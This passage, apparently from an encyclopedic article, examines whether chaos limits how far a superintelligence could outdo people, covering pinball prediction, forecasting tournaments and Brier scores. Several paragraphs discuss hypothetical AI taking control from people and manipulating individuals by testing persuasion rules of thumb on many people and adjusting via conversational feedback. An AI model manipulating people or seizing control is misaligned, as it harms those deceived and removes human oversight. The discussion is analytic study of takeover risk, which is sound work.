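Critics also object that if chaos is common and planning requires prediction, then planning must fail for people too. Yet people have planned well enough to travel to the Moon and live in Antarctica. Anyone who claims that a superintelligence would have little advantage over people must show that people have already found nearly all the useful regularities in the world, and that only unpredictable and uncontrollable processes are left. Critics see no reason to believe this, especially since we expect human science and technology to keep improving.

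Chaos limits how far ahead any pinball player can predict, but a player who measures the ball's position more precisely can still have a large advantage. A player who knows the position to within 0.1 mm can predict about 3 bounces, and one who knows it to within a nanometre can predict about 10. The second player wins any contest decided between the fourth bounce and the tenth. If the contest depends on the fiftieth bounce of an untouched ball, neither has an advantage.

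To take control from people, a machine would only have to outperform them and their tools, which is a much lower standard than perfect prediction. Critics describe a pinball player that matches the best human's skill, never gets tired, times every flip precisely and plays in many places at once. That player would win every competition without predicting the ball any further ahead than its rivals. They also imagine a machine that does the work of trillions of capable people, each thinking at a hundred times human speed. It could do vastly more than humanity can today without being omniscient.

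Superior skill still does not guarantee victory. One defender of the view that there is a ceiling on what intelligence can achieve uses the example of the board game Go, in which a weaker player can start with extra stones. An average player with enough of them would beat even a perfect opponent. Likewise, someone with better plans can lose to someone with more factories, money or information. But this limit comes from unequal resources and would exist in a world without chaos. It also depends on who has more resources, and people keep giving more to AI systems.

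AI Impacts accepts much of this. It says a machine could beat people at pinball by reacting faster or by hitting the ball so that it avoids the most chaotic parts of the board. It also thinks people aided by narrow AI, meaning programs built for particular tasks, are unlikely to compete effectively with a superintelligence. Many things that people do badly do not seem inherently unpredictable, and intelligence gives some advantage even when there is chaos. The ceiling argument still shows that certain forecasts are impossible, but the calculation does not settle how large an advantage a superintelligence would have in business, science or war.

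### Predicting a particular person

Heninger and Johnson expect chaos to matter for manipulating people as well. Individual neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, though they do not always do so. When they do, according to AI Impacts, small differences typically start to matter within a second. Where a brain is chaotic, even the most accurate copy physically possible would soon stop behaving like the original, so a machine could not choose its words by testing thousands on a simulated listener and picking those that worked.

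Whether this limits manipulation depends on how much of human behaviour the chaos affects. Heninger and Johnson say it is unresolved whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic, and whether it amplifies atomic uncertainties enough to affect behaviour. AI Impacts adds that people clearly are predictable some of the time. Someone can often guess how a friend will react by imagining being in the friend's place, without knowing anything about individual neurons.

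Critics answer that manipulators do not need a simulation, because people already deceive each other with rules of thumb about fear, vanity and trust. A machine could test such rules on many people and keep the ones that work. It could also use feedback, adjusting what it says as a conversation develops. AI Impacts suggests that the ceiling on persuasion may be fairly low, and proposes studying the most effective brainwashing that people have achieved, but had not done so. Chaos gives a good reason to doubt that anyone could script a person's behaviour for days in advance, but persuasion requires much less than that.

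The two also argue that chaos makes it harder to copy a brain on a computer, so anyone who expected artificial general intelligence to come from copying brains should be less confident that it will be built. Critics reply that a machine can think as well as a person without reproducing a particular person's future thoughts, which may be impossible. If chaos is useful to a brain only because it makes behaviour irregular, a random number generator can supply that irregularity.

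### Is the forecasting of human affairs near its ceiling?

No one knows of equations for elections, wars or markets that could be used to calculate a growth factor like the pinball's. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor nevertheless argue that human forecasters are already close to the best possible performance, and they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events.

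AI Impacts discusses a related argument by Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, who think that high intelligence matters most for short-term goals, where detailed prediction is possible, and that long-term goals depend more on rules of thumb. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive abilities than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They infer that a chief executive with AI advisers might run a company about as well as an advanced AI.

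AI Impacts finds something interesting in this but thinks it should consider how chaotic or complex a problem is, not just how far away its outcome lies. Good rules of thumb are also hard to find and use, so the best performance may still require great skill even when additional intelligence brings less benefit. The Swedish data may have a simpler explanation. If chief executives also need charisma, and few people have both charisma and the highest cognitive ability, companies will sometimes choose the more charismatic candidate. The data record only who holds these jobs, so they don't measure how much better someone could do them.

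Markets are also hard to predict because people react to forecasts. If traders discover that a share always rises on Fridays, they buy it on Thursdays and the pattern disappears. AI Impacts therefore doubts that chaos is the right model for markets. The best forecaster may still profit from a pattern that others have not found, so this kind of unpredictability can make a slight advantage over everyone else more valuable.

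### What a forecasting tournament can measure

In a forecasting tournament, people or AI systems give probabilities for future events, and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better.

Suppose that the best possible use of the available information gives an event a probability of p, and that a forecaster says f. The expected score is

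p·(1 − p) + (f − p)².

The second term measures the forecaster's lack of skill and is zero if f equals p. Nobody with the same information can remove the first term. If p is 0.8, a perfect forecaster scores 0.16 on average and one who says 0.7 scores 0.17.

A tournament measures only the total. An average of 0.17 might mean that the forecaster is almost perfect and the questions are hard, or that the best possible score was 0.05 and the forecaster missed most of the available evidence. The organisers cannot tell which from the scores, because each event happens only once and they never observe p.

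Comparing two forecasters on the same questions is more informative, because the first term is the same for both if they have the same information. But a small difference takes many questions to detect. In the example, the average difference is 0.01 per question, but chance makes it vary by about 0.08 from one question to the next. It takes about 250 independent questions for the average difference to reach twice its typical random error. Many tournament questions are not independent, because a single election or war can decide several of them.

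If an AI system reliably scored better than the best human teams with the same information, this would show that people had not reached the ceiling on those questions, and it would count directly against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. It would not show where the ceiling is, since a later system might do better. A tie would be harder to interpret, because both sides might be near the ceiling, or the AI system might have picked up people's blind spots by learning from their writing.

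The best possible score also depends on information. Someone who knows only that a coin is fair can give heads a probability of one half, but someone who can film the toss can make a better prediction before the coin lands. A forecaster with better opinion polls or satellite images may likewise face a lower minimum score than one who reads the newspapers. A tournament can therefore rank present forecasters under its own conditions, but establishing a limit like the pinball's would require knowing how fast errors grow in human affairs and how small the starting error can be made.
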